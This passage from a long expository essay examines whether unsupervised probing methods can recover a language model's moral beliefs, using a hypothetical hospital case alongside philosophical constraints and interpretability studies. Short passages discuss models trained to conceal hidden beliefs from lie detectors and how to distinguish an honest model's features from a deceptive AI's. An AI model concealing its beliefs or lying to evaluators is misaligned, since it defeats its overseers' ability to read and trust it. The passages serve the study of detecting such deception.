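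The methods failed for different reasons. CCS separated the items by subject, as in the bottom row. As in the earlier example of questions about patients and colleagues, a probe can pass the consistency test by answering "yes" to one topic and "no" to the other. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different subjects is unrealistic and made this failure more likely. But a researcher who added arithmetic to a list of moral claims in order to determine the probe's sign would create the same mixture.

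Bootstrapping failed in the way the middle row describes. It handled the mathematics well but marked all the politically liberal answers correct. Marking all the conservative answers correct would have been just as coherent. ICM might well do the same, since it also rewards labels that follow a recognisable pattern, but Canavan and colleagues did not run it on this mixture.

The liberal labels have several possible explanations. The model might hold liberal views, or it might have inferred that the unnamed speaker in the prompt was liberal. Liberal answers might also resemble the well-argued answers that tend to accompany the word "True" in its training text. Someone who thinks liberal positions are morally correct could regard the result as a success. The scores do not distinguish among these explanations. Running the method again with a named conservative speaker would test whether the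 labels depend on the speaker. Rewriting the conservative claims in the style of the liberal ones would test whether the labels depend on style.

Canavan and colleagues showed that a probe trained with labels could do well on the mixture, but they had trained it to output 0.5 for every political claim. The probe could do this just by recognising that a claim was political, so its success does not show that the model was undecided about those claims. The hospital could test for indecision by comparing its readout on easy and disputed claims about the same subject, such as consent to treatment. If the readout is equally confident about both, the hospital should not treat that confidence as evidence.

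### Scoring on claims where the candidates disagree

The remaining check compares the labelling with specific candidate features. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 moral claims and has established what most people think of each and what a utilitarian would say. The two verdicts agree on 900 claims. A purely utilitarian labelling would score 90% against the consensus labels, and a researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the search had recovered public opinion. The researcher can use the 900 shared verdicts to help fix the sign, but needs the other 100 claims to tell the two candidates apart.

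Suppose the hospital's readout matches the shared verdict on 855 of the 900 claims and the consensus on 62 of the other 100. Because each claim has only two labels, the readout must match the utilitarian verdict on the remaining 38.

| Labels used for scoring | 900 agreed claims | 100 disputed claims | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 855 | 62 | 917 (91.7%) |
| Utilitarianism | 855 | 38 | 893 (89.3%) |

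The overall scores differ by only 2.4 points, but the scores on the disputed claims differ by 24. With only 100 disputed claims, the standard 95% interval for agreement with consensus is 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 52% to 72%. This result favours consensus over utilitarianism, but the readout matches neither well. If it tracked consensus with the same 5% error rate it has on the agreed claims, it would match consensus on about 95 of the disputed ones.

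The hospital could look at the 38 exceptions to see why they occur. If most of them concern animals, the readout may follow a persona whose views are ordinary except on animals. If the exceptions change from run to run, they are probably noise.

Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 360 disputed claims. If one claim in ten is disputed, that means collecting 3,600 claims, so it is less work to write disputed ones deliberately. They must also differ from one another. If the 100 claims are ten cases with ten wordings each, and the readout gives the same result for every wording of a case, the effective sample size is ten and the interval runs from about 32% to 92%.

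The search may also have found a simpler feature, such as unpleasant language. Most people condemn pushing someone to their death to save five others and accept eating a roast chicken, while a utilitarian might say the opposite about both. A probe that detected only unpleasant language would match the majority view on both. Testing the probe on acts that sound unpleasant but are widely accepted, such as the amputation mentioned earlier, would help to reveal this.

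This method cannot separate some candidates. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for truth might instead detect whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". This property also passes the consistency test, because the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it does not always add up to 1. Researchers can expose such a probe for facts by testing it on well-documented truths that few people know. The moral counterpart is "wrong and widely condemned". The hospital would need an act that is wrong but that most people accept to distinguish this from "wrong", and an act that most people condemn but that is not wrong to distinguish it from "widely condemned". Nobody can supply either kind of example without already taking a side on a moral question.

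The hospital's table also omits the model's own belief, since no survey or theory provides labels for it. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to hold a particular belief and conceal it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes research of this kind on lie detection, which found that many earlier models trained for such tests lacked a verified hidden belief, making the results hard to interpret. The researchers built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A similar experiment with a planted moral belief could show whether a search recovers what a model believes, but that belief could be false.

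In the film-review experiment, the researchers knew whether each review was positive, so they could tell that the probe had followed Alice instead of the right answer. Nobody knows the right answers to the 100 disputed moral claims. If the consensus is right about all of them, the hospital's readout is 62% accurate, and if utilitarianism is right about all of them, it is 38% accurate. If each is right about some, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Testing 10,000 disputed claims would show much more precisely how often the readout matches the consensus, but it would not narrow the range of possible accuracies.

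## Narrowing the candidates with moral logic and agreed cases

The hospital can't learn whether the consensus is right from how often a readout matches it. CCS only requires a claim and its denial to get opposite labels, so all 64 labellings of the six claims (about the push, factory-farmed meat, the lie to a murderer, the broken promise, torture for fun and luxuries) pass. The hospital could try to exclude some of these labellings based on their content, either by adding rules about how moral claims fit together or by fixing the labels of a few claims it feels sure about.

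### Wrong, permitted and obligatory

Deontic logic is the study of how notions such as "obligatory" and "permitted" constrain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents the traditional scheme, in which every act is exactly one of obligatory, impermissible or optional. An act is permitted if it is obligatory or optional.

Suppose the hospital adds the claims "this is permitted" and "this is obligatory" for each of the six acts. The three claims about one act have eight possible labellings, but only three fit the scheme, so the total for all 18 claims falls from 8⁶ = 262,144 to 3⁶ = 729. All 64 labellings of the original six claims remain possible, because we can mark each act wrong or not wrong and then choose its other two labels to fit. These 64 include the labelling on which torture for fun is the only acceptable act.

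The scheme rules out more labellings when a list covers both an act and its omission. Suppose a list contains "it was wrong to give the painkiller" and "it was wrong to withhold it". Marking both true would make giving the drug both impermissible and obligatory, which the scheme does not allow, so three of the four labellings remain. This step relies on the disputed premise that obligations cannot conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the traditional scheme is equivalent to that principle, given the usual definitions.

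Defenders of genuine moral dilemmas think that they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows which principles they have to give up. Applied to the nurse, one of its arguments runs as follows:

1. The nurse ought to relieve the patient's agony.
2. The nurse ought to follow the protocol.
3. Following the protocol means not relieving the agony.
4. If we ought to do something, we ought to do whatever it necessarily involves.
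5. So the nurse ought not to relieve the agony.
6. No act is both obligatory and forbidden, so steps 1 and 5 cannot both be true.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a dilemma and do not contradict each other. Deriving the contradiction requires the principles in steps 4 and 6, and defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the principle in step 4. A similar argument assumes that we can always do what we ought to do, and that two separate duties add up to a duty to do both. E. J. Lemmon rejected the first assumption, and Bernard Williams rejected the second. Opponents of dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep the principles and deny that there are genuine dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Opponents can say that her duty is to save one or the other, and that she fulfils it whichever she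 chooses.

If the hospital imposes the traditional scheme, it takes the opponents' side. The search can then no longer return the view that the nurse would have done wrong either way, even if the model holds that view or the view is true. Some error theorists would also object, because they think that no act is morally wrong or morally permitted, while the scheme implies that every act is permitted if none is wrong.

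### Transitivity of "better than"

The rule of transitivity states that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. None of the six claims compares two outcomes, so the rule again eliminates none of the 64 labellings. It eliminates many more when the claims are comparisons. Four outcomes give six comparisons and, leaving out ties, 64 labellings, of which only 24 correspond to a ranking from best to worst. Ten outcomes give 45 comparisons, and the rule reduces about 35 trillion labellings to 3.6 million. However, it allows every possible ranking, including those that rank an atrocity as the best outcome.

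In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has asked audiences for many years. The first is whether it is better to suffer a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain. The second is which of two very long lives is better. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which the victim later forgets, and the other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the lives last.

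These answers conflict with transitivity. By the first answer, two years of torture are better than four years of slightly milder pain, which are better than eight years of still milder pain, and so on until the pain is no worse than one extra bite a month. Transitivity then implies the life with torture is better than the life with the extra bite. Temkin estimates that well over 95% of people give the usual answer to each question. If so, at least 90% give both.

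If the hospital's list included these comparisons, transitivity would exclude a labelling that recorded what most people say. It would not exclude the labelling of a utilitarian who adds up pain over time and accepts that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Transitivity could therefore help rule out a human simulator, but philosophers disagree about whether the view it excludes is false. Temkin used to argue that "better than" is not transitive. He now considers that claim too strong and concludes only that transitivity and the two popular judgments cannot all be right. He says people are deeply divided over which to give up. Some critics blame the long series of small steps and compare the argument to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time.

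### Treating like cases alike

Most philosophers accept supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. R. M. Hare, who made the idea prominent in ethics in 1952, thought that someone who called one act right and an exactly similar act wrong would seem to be misusing the words. He also held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that a verdict on one case commits us to the same verdict on every case like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes an "ascriptive" version of supervenience, under which anyone who judges two apparently identical cases differently makes a mistake. An anti-realist can accept this version because it applies directly to judgments and does not assume that there are moral facts.

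The six acts are all different, so the rule removes none of the 64 labellings. If the hospital adds a copy of each claim with only the people's names changed, the rule cuts the labellings of the twelve claims from 4,096 to 64, but these are the original 64 with each label repeated for the copy. Act utilitarianism and strict Kantianism both satisfy the rule because each applies the same principles to every case.

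No two real patients are alike, so the hospital has to decide which differences to ignore. It would presumably ignore a patient's name, but might not ignore age or consent. If a nurse can save only one of two patients and one is the nurse's own child, most people think the relationship matters, whereas an act utilitarian gives it no weight in itself. Telling the search to ignore more differences lets the rule remove more labellings, but it also builds more of the hospital's own moral views into the result.

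Two descriptions of the same act are an exception, because there is no difference to weigh. The rule therefore requires the same verdict on the treatment mentioned earlier, whether it is described by how many patients it saves or by how many die.

Philosophers dispute supervenience less than the other rules. Gideon Rosen calls it the least controversial thesis in metaethics, although he and Anandi Hattiangadi doubt that it holds across all possible worlds. Their doubts hardly affect the hospital, whose cases all come from the actual world. Debbie Roberts raises a more relevant objection. Concepts such as courage combine description with evaluation, and she doubts that we can always explain in purely non-moral terms why an act is courageous. The usual reply is that it is hard to believe one of two otherwise identical acts could be courageous and the other not.

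### Complete theories and links between acts

A complete moral theory can easily pass all three tests. For example, a theory could score every option using only the non-moral facts, and define an act as wrong if the person could have chosen an option with a higher score.

1. If A has a higher number than B and B has a higher number than C, A has a higher number than C, so the theory's rankings are transitive.
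2. Two cases with the same facts and the same options get the same numbers, so the theory treats like cases alike.
3. In any finite set of options, at least one has the highest number and so is not wrong. The theory therefore creates no dilemmas.

Act utilitarianism is a theory of this kind, with total well-being as the number. A theory that uses minus total well-being also passes, and it requires people to cause as much misery as they can. If each of the six acts has only one alternative and there are no ties, this theory reverses every label in the utilitarian column, so torture for fun is labeled "not wrong".

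To exclude any of the 64 labellings, a rule has to connect different acts. Suppose the hospital adds two implications:

- If it is wrong to lie to the murderer, it is wrong to break a promise for a small gain.
- If it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, it is wrong to buy luxuries while others starve.

Each implication excludes one of the four ways to label its pair of claims, leaving three. The remaining two claims, about the push and torture, have four possible labellings, so 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 labellings are left. The implication about lying removes none of the four named outlooks. The one about meat removes the animal-rights persona, who condemns eating meat but not buying luxuries.

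Neither implication is a truth of logic. An animal-rights campaigner could reply that paying for animals to suffer is worse than failing to help people who are already starving. The hospital would need a moral argument against this reply. If it accepts an implication only because it already believes that both acts are wrong, the implication adds no independent support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels proposes a similar condition for reflective equilibrium, that the background theories supporting a moral principle must not rest on the same judgments as the principle.

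Logic connects general claims to their instances, so "All lying is wrong" implies "lying to the murderer is wrong". But adding the general claim to the list does not restrict the labels of the original six, because the search can mark the general claim false. There is also little evidence about how richer rules would work in practice. Canavan and colleagues mention consistency properties more sophisticated than those of CCS and bootstrapping, but did not study them.

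### Adding anchor cases

An anchor fixes one label directly. If no other rule restricts the anchored claims, k anchors divide the number of labellings by 2ᵏ. The table combines anchors with the two implications.

| Constraints | Labellings left | Named outlooks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two implications | 36 | Animal-rights persona |
| Torture for fun is wrong | 32 | None |
| Torture and breaking the promise are wrong | 16 | Act utilitarianism |
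| Two implications and both anchors | 12 | Animal-rights persona, act utilitarianism |

The two anchors cut the 36 labellings to twelve. Independent anchors would have cut them to nine, but the implication about lying had already excluded some of the labellings that the promise anchor would otherwise have removed.

The torture anchor halves the number of labellings but removes none of the named outlooks, and more anchors of this kind wouldn't remove any either. If the hospital has 100 claims and uses as anchors 20 on which all four outlooks agree, the number of labellings falls by a factor of about a million, but all four outlooks remain. A labelling chosen by coin tosses has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 anchors, while a feature that gets each anchor right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, has a 36% chance. Agreed anchors therefore exclude arbitrary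 labellings well, but a linear probe fitted to a long list of claims could not express most of those labellings anyway.

The promise anchor removes the utilitarian outlook only because the utilitarian in the example rejects that anchor. To eliminate one of the named outlooks, the hospital has to treat as known a claim that the outlook's defenders deny.

Some realists think that a few anchors are more than widely shared opinions. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that certain claims, which they call "moral fixed points", are conceptual truths, meaning that they are true because of the concepts they contain. One example is that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, reply that our concepts guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. They compare such claims to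 the claim that God rewards benevolence, which a Christian might regard as essential to Christianity but which cannot be true by definition, since it is not true by definition that God exists.

The conditional version would require torture for fun to be wrong if any of the six acts is wrong. This leaves 33 labellings, while the unconditional anchor leaves 32. The extra one is the error theorist's labelling, on which none of the acts is wrong.

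Evers and Streumer also imagine an "anti-moralist" whose concept of "wrong-anti" guides blame and motivation just as our concept of wrongness does. For the anti-moralist, it is a conceptual truth that stopping recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. We cannot show that the anti-moralist is mistaken by appealing to our own concepts, because the anti-moralist can appeal to theirs in the same way. The hospital can use the torture anchor to specify which concept it wants a probe to track, but it needs some other reason to think that this concept is the one that should guide people.

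### Whether anchors import human belief

The hospital chose a label-free method partly because it distrusted human labels, but an anchor is a human label. Because the hospital chose anchors that people agree about, a readout of what people would say matches all of them, while a readout of the moral truth would fail if people were wrong about even one. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, the agreed anchors could have included the claim that slavery is permissible, and the search would then have rejected any labelling that marked slavery as wrong.

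Defenders of anchors can reply, as defenders of reflective equilibrium do, that moral inquiry can only start from considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls held that the people making these judgments should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. The hospital could apply these conditions when choosing its anchors, for example by excluding the judgments of managers defending a lawsuit about the case.

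Rawls also thought we could set aside judgments we have little confidence in. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection begins. Suppose someone with far-right commitments feels a weak and confused attraction to equality. If they kept only their confident judgments, they would discard the one most likely to correct the rest. If the hospital keeps only the verdicts its staff are surest of, it may lose early signs that a common practice is wrong.

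Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", which we may revise later. The hospital could likewise treat an anchor as strong evidence, so that a labelling that violated it would lose points but remain a candidate. This would make a mistaken anchor less damaging, but the hospital would then have to decide when to overrule one. In reflective equilibrium, we give up a judgment because an argument or a more convincing principle persuades us. CCS and ICM return labels without reasons, so a high coherence score alone would be a poor reason to decide that torture is acceptable. The hospital would have to work out what principle might explain the labels and whether there was a good argument for it.

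Anchors therefore bring human belief into the search. This is less worrying if people's considered judgments are a reasonable guide to moral truth, but the search cannot show that they are.

### Combining easy labels with label-free probes

Outside ethics, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether easy labelled examples could help select the truthful feature from several candidates found in hard, unlabelled data. Their easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger. In early tests on mathematics problems, adding other sets of easy statements made little difference.

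One method trained a single probe by minimising a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones. For the other methods, Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, either with random weights or taken from the leading PCA directions, and combined the probes' scores in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels and adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples. Otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its answers so that probes with opposite signs do not cancel out.

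Easy-case weighting first measures how often each probe scores a true number statement above a false one. If this happens with probability a, the probe's weight is proportional to e^((a − 0.5)/0.1). A probe with a = 0.9 therefore gets about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of a probe at chance (a = 0.5). But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble of 128 were all at chance, the good probe would have only about 30% of the total weight.

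The gains were partial. On the statements by public figures, the PCA ensembles were the only methods that tracked accuracy better than political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy, but they did not repeat this on the news comments. On the mixture of mathematics and political values, the new methods had a relative confidence below 60%, like the others. The PCA ensemble with easy-case weighting was also poor at ranking correct mathematics above incorrect. Rescaling the probes so that their scores varied equally made the ensembles worse on the problems with a professor's opinion added.

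Easy labels can help settle a probe's sign, but these comparisons understate that benefit because Canavan and colleagues used the answer key to choose the sign of the fully unsupervised probes, which the hospital could not do.

In ethics, easy-case weighting could reproduce the consensus. Suppose an ensemble contains one probe for each of the four named outlooks, and the easy cases are moral claims on which all four agree. If every probe ranks the easy cases perfectly, all four get the same weight. On the six claims, the ensemble would then label the push, the broken promise and torture wrong, each by a majority. It would label the lie and the luxuries acceptable, and split evenly on meat. These five clear verdicts match the consensus, even though the weighting gave the consensus probe no advantage. A different mixture of outlooks would give different verdicts, so the hospital would learn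 more by keeping the probes separate and comparing their labels.

### What makes a moral case hard

A hard mathematics problem usually needs more steps than an easy one, and both have a right answer, but a moral case can be hard for other reasons. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the student's problem was uncertainty about the consequences, and that he should have gone if he had known he would make a real difference to the war. Others think his two obligations were equally weighty however much he knew.

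Training a probe on easy cases could help if a hard case is difficult only because its facts are uncertain. Suppose everyone agrees that the nurse should relieve the patient's pain as long as the drug will not shorten the patient's life, but the medical evidence on whether it will is complicated. The probe could learn from easy cases how such facts bear on the verdict, and the model's medical knowledge might then be enough to settle the hard one.

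Easy cases are less informative when the difficulty is a conflict between principles, since most of them are easy because the principles agree. The exceptions are conflicts that nearly everyone resolves the same way. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that we should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. This verdict rules out any theory on which repaying a debt always comes first. It does not settle how the hospital should weigh the nurse's duty to follow protocol against the patient's agony.

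A hard case may also have no right answer, and the probe's output should then be close to 0.5. Easy cases all have confident labels, so a probe trained only on them gets no examples of this kind. The hospital could add contested cases with a target of 0.5, but it would first have to decide which disagreements have no right answer and which have one that one side has missed.

Moral questions that people once disagreed about offer a partial test of whether easy cases can guide hard ones. A researcher could train a model only on text from before 1800, choose anchors that people of that time agreed on, and see how the search labelled slavery. If the search labelled slavery wrong, it would have departed from a view widespread at the time. But some writers of the period already opposed slavery, so the search might only have found an abolitionist persona. Counting the result as a success would also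 assume that slavery is wrong, which is an anchor from our own time.

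## Narrowing the candidates by their role in the model and their recurrence

Using moral rules and anchor cases to select a labelling by its content brings the hospital's own moral views into the search. The hospital could instead test whether each candidate feature persists when the model adopts another persona, affects the model's choices, and appears in other models. Passing these tests would not establish that a feature is the model's own moral belief or that it is true, and either could hold without the other.

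### Listing the features and choosing one

Burns planned to list a model's few truth-like features and then choose among them. The search would find one feature with a low loss, then another low-loss feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns suggested two ways to tell, without labels, which feature on the list was the model's own belief.

One test uses questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for what people would say should be near 0.5 on these questions, because people don't know the answers, while a feature for what the model believes should be near 0 or 1. Another test is meant to rule out features for what a deceptive AI would say. If one candidate represents what an honest AI would say and the other what a deceptive AI would say, the deceptive AI is lying whenever the two disagree. It has to keep track of its lies, so its representations should predict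 the disagreements better than the honest AI's do.

The procedure is harder to apply to ethics, starting with the search for uncorrelated features. On the six claims discussed earlier, the labels for the consensus and for strict Kantianism have a correlation of 0.71, because they differ only on lying to the murderer. A search that found the consensus first and then required the next feature to be uncorrelated with it would miss strict Kantianism, and would also miss the model's own belief if the model mostly agreed with the consensus. The hospital could reduce this problem by measuring the correlation only on disputed claims.

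The confidence test assumes that the model knows something people don't. Public opinion on the nurse's case might be near 0.5 because people are divided, but the model may be undecided too. A simulated compliance officer would be confident, so the test could select the officer's view instead of the model's. The test for lies has a similar weakness, because a sincere Kantian persona who disagrees with the model has no lies to keep track of.

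Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would be easy to pick out the model's knowledge even from a short list. They expect a very capable model to simulate other capable systems, possibly including one that is almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question. A moral example would be a persona who shares all the model's views except on nurses who break protocol. Only cases involving such nurses would distinguish the persona from the model, and the hospital does not know the model's view of those cases. Farquhar and colleagues also suspect that some features appear only under particular prompts, so a list compiled under one prompt could omit the model's own view.

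If the selection did work, the hospital would learn what the model believes. But as the faulty pump example showed, it would have less reason to trust the model's moral beliefs than its factual ones.

### Normalising clusters of similar questions

A researcher can remove some rival features before fitting a probe. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) changed how CCS subtracts the averages. They first average the two halves of each contrast pair. The answer word and its correctness have opposite values in the two halves, so they largely cancel out, leaving what the halves share, such as the topic. The researchers then use an algorithm to cluster pairs with similar averages, and subtract the "Yes" and "No" averages separately within each cluster.

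Subtracting averages within each cluster handles the earlier example of questions about patients and colleagues, where the usual subtraction did not remove the product of the answer word and the topic. Among the patient questions alone, the product is 1 in every "Yes" text and −1 in every "No" text, so subtracting that cluster's averages removes it.

Laurito and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with film reviews on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

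| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

They also failed to reproduce the finding that almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's dislike of capitalism. Ordinary CCS was highly accurate in the same experiment on three other models, so the finding may have been specific to the model that Farquhar and colleagues used.

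On moral claims, the subtraction would remove the verdict along with the distraction if the algorithm put all the serious harms in one cluster and every act in it was wrong. The method also needs the rival feature to vary between questions. If the whole list implies the same unnamed speaker, the questions can't be clustered by speaker. When Laurito and colleagues used the prompt about a careful professor on a set of true and false claims, CCS's accuracy rose from about 66% to 76%, with or without clustering. They conclude that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. The method could remove the verdict of a randomly chosen colleague, but it would not remove a readout of the consensus.

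### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

To test whether probes can find the correct answer when a model gives a persona's answer, researchers need to know how the two differ. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created known differences by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

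The researchers fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, measuring how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one. Probes trained on Bob's own answers did this 53% of the time, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts 87% of the time. The best labelled probe closed 75% of that gap, and CCS and PCA each closed 54%. The right answer was still readable in the middle layers, but in later layers the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead.

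The label-free methods did much worse when the researchers fitted them to all the data, including Bob's prompts. CCS then closed 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. This weakens their appeal to the hospital, which is that it could fit them directly to hard cases. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the methods' main strength is a bias towards features that persist across contexts, and that doing without labels brought no direct benefit. With Mistral 7B, CCS fitted to Alice's easy questions also did worse when the wording varied, closing none of the gap, compared with 67% when every question had the same format. Ending every varied prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised the figure to 52%.

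In a moral version, researchers could train a model to condemn rule-breaking when the prompt names one ward manager and excuse it when the prompt names another. If a probe found the same verdict in both contexts, that verdict would be a better candidate for the model's own belief than one that changed with the name. But the probe might also find the consensus view in both contexts, since knowing what most people think helps to predict what either manager will say.

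### What a persona changes inside the model

A chatbot's usual voice may be a persona. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, a theory that training produces an assistant by selecting and refining one of the many characters a pretrained model has learned. It also describes related work that found a dominant direction in the activations for how strongly a model is acting as its default assistant. If the theory is right, "the model's own moral belief" could mean either the assistant character's view or a view that the model represents regardless of which character it plays.

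For facts, there is evidence of the second kind of belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. It used truth probes to score false claims that the persona would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a persona raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by them 14% of the time.

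Deeper training had more effect. A method that teaches a character from a written description of its outlook raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the claims 62% of the time. The researchers also trained models on harmful medical advice, which is known to cause misbehaviour well outside medicine. This raised scores by 0.28 for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. A trained persona may therefore be harder to separate from the model's beliefs than a prompted one.

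Contested moral claims appear to be less stable than Darwin's mistakes. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of morality probe on pairs of everyday actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully that you are ill and lying about being ill. The probes were about 99% accurate on new everyday actions, and accuracy stayed high when a prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The researchers also applied the probes to controversial actions on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. For actions that conservatives were expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

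Truth probes also shifted on contested factual claims, such as claims about election fraud, so the difference between morals and facts doesn't fully explain the contrast with the historical personas. The contrast may partly reflect where the researchers read the activations. Kozlowski and colleagues read them just before the model's reply, where the persona's answer may already be forming, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement.

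If the hospital kept only the verdicts that stayed the same across personas, it might keep those on questions where nobody needs advice and discard the verdict on the nurse. With no persona in the prompt, the probes classified most of the liberal stances as acceptable, which could reflect the model's own view or that of the character it plays by default. Consistency across personas is also weak evidence of moral truth, because a prejudice shared by writers of every outlook would also stay the same across personas.

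### Changing a feature to see whether the choice changes

A belief normally affects what its holder does, so the hospital could alter a candidate feature and see whether the model's advice changes. It could remove the output of some of the model's components, or it could steer the model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs.

In each of 14 models, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* identified ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that shifted moral answers. Removing them reduced the models' preference for the better of two acts by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing them eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. But removing them weakened the non-moral judgments the study tested, such as those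 about manners, just as much.

The same study found a single direction that shifted all these judgments in every model, including judgments of how good a thing or a situation is. The models also represented which standard applied. Removing the direction associated with moral words from eight models reduced the preference for the morally better act by 2 to 11% in seven of them. The six directions that Reblitz-Richardson found, for categories such as care and loyalty, also mark what a sentence is about. The two studies suggest that models have several directions for the subject of a moral question and largely use one direction for good and bad in both moral and non-moral judgments.

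Researchers have found it harder to isolate a direction for one moral theory. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a direction for whether a question is framed around rules or consequences. Adding it to a Qwen model shifted the log-odds of the verdict by an average of 1.7, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. The larger shift shows that the direction does more than disturb the model, but it could still act through something that both kinds of moral reasoning share.

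Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested for this by comparing the directions for two competing theories. They recorded a model's activations when it was told to apply Kantian ethics and when it was given a neutral instruction, and took the difference as the Kantian direction. They built a utilitarian direction the same way. Another model then scored every response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

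Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, by a combined 0.75 to 1 point. The two steering directions moved both scores in the same way, so steering did not separate the theories. In all three models, the advantage of using the matching direction was reliably below 1/12 of a point. At the higher steering strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical word for word.

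This is because the two directions are nearly the same. Suppose the Kantian direction is (4, 1) and the utilitarian one is (4, −1), where the first number stands for applying some moral theory and the second for which theory. The second number contributes 1 of the 17 units of squared length, or about 6%. Xu and Sun measured a share of 5 to 8%. If steering with the Kantian direction changed the model's advice, the hospital would have to check that the utilitarian direction did not change it in the same way before concluding that the model had been using Kantian ethics.

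Steering can also change more than researchers intend. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steering along directions for moral concerns shifted political ideology as well as answers to a moral questionnaire. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that strong steering towards consequentialist or emotional considerations reduced accuracy on ETHICS, while steering towards personal relationships left it largely unchanged.

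Perhaps no single theory guides a model's choices. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about moral scenarios in four steps, and used another model to judge which of five ethical theories each step drew on. The main theory changed at 55 to 58% of the transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18% of responses kept to one theory throughout. The prompt asked for "multiple perspectives" at the third step, which probably encouraged some of the switching.

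Huang and colleagues could predict the mix of theories from activations in many layers, but steering had inconsistent effects. In Qwen 2.5 72B, steering raised the accuracy advantage of responses that kept to one theory from 2.8 to 4.0 points, but in Llama 3.3 70B it lowered the advantage from 1.3 points to −0.2. Only the steered models were compressed, so compression may have caused some of the change. Either way, the researchers could not tell from reading a feature in the activations what changing it would do.

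Suppose the hospital finds a direction that reliably reverses the model's advice about the nurse. The direction could represent the model's own belief, or it could represent the compliance officer's view if the model was playing the officer during the test. The hospital should therefore repeat the test under several personas and check whether the direction also changes the model's actions. For example, it could give the model access to the incident-reporting system and see whether the direction affects whether the model reports the nurse.

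The causal test provides little evidence of moral truth, because a mistaken belief can guide conduct as effectively as a correct one. The test might even exclude a correct verdict. A model could represent that verdict because a philosopher in its training text defended it, yet never act on it because later training rewarded more popular answers.

### Agreement between models and after argument

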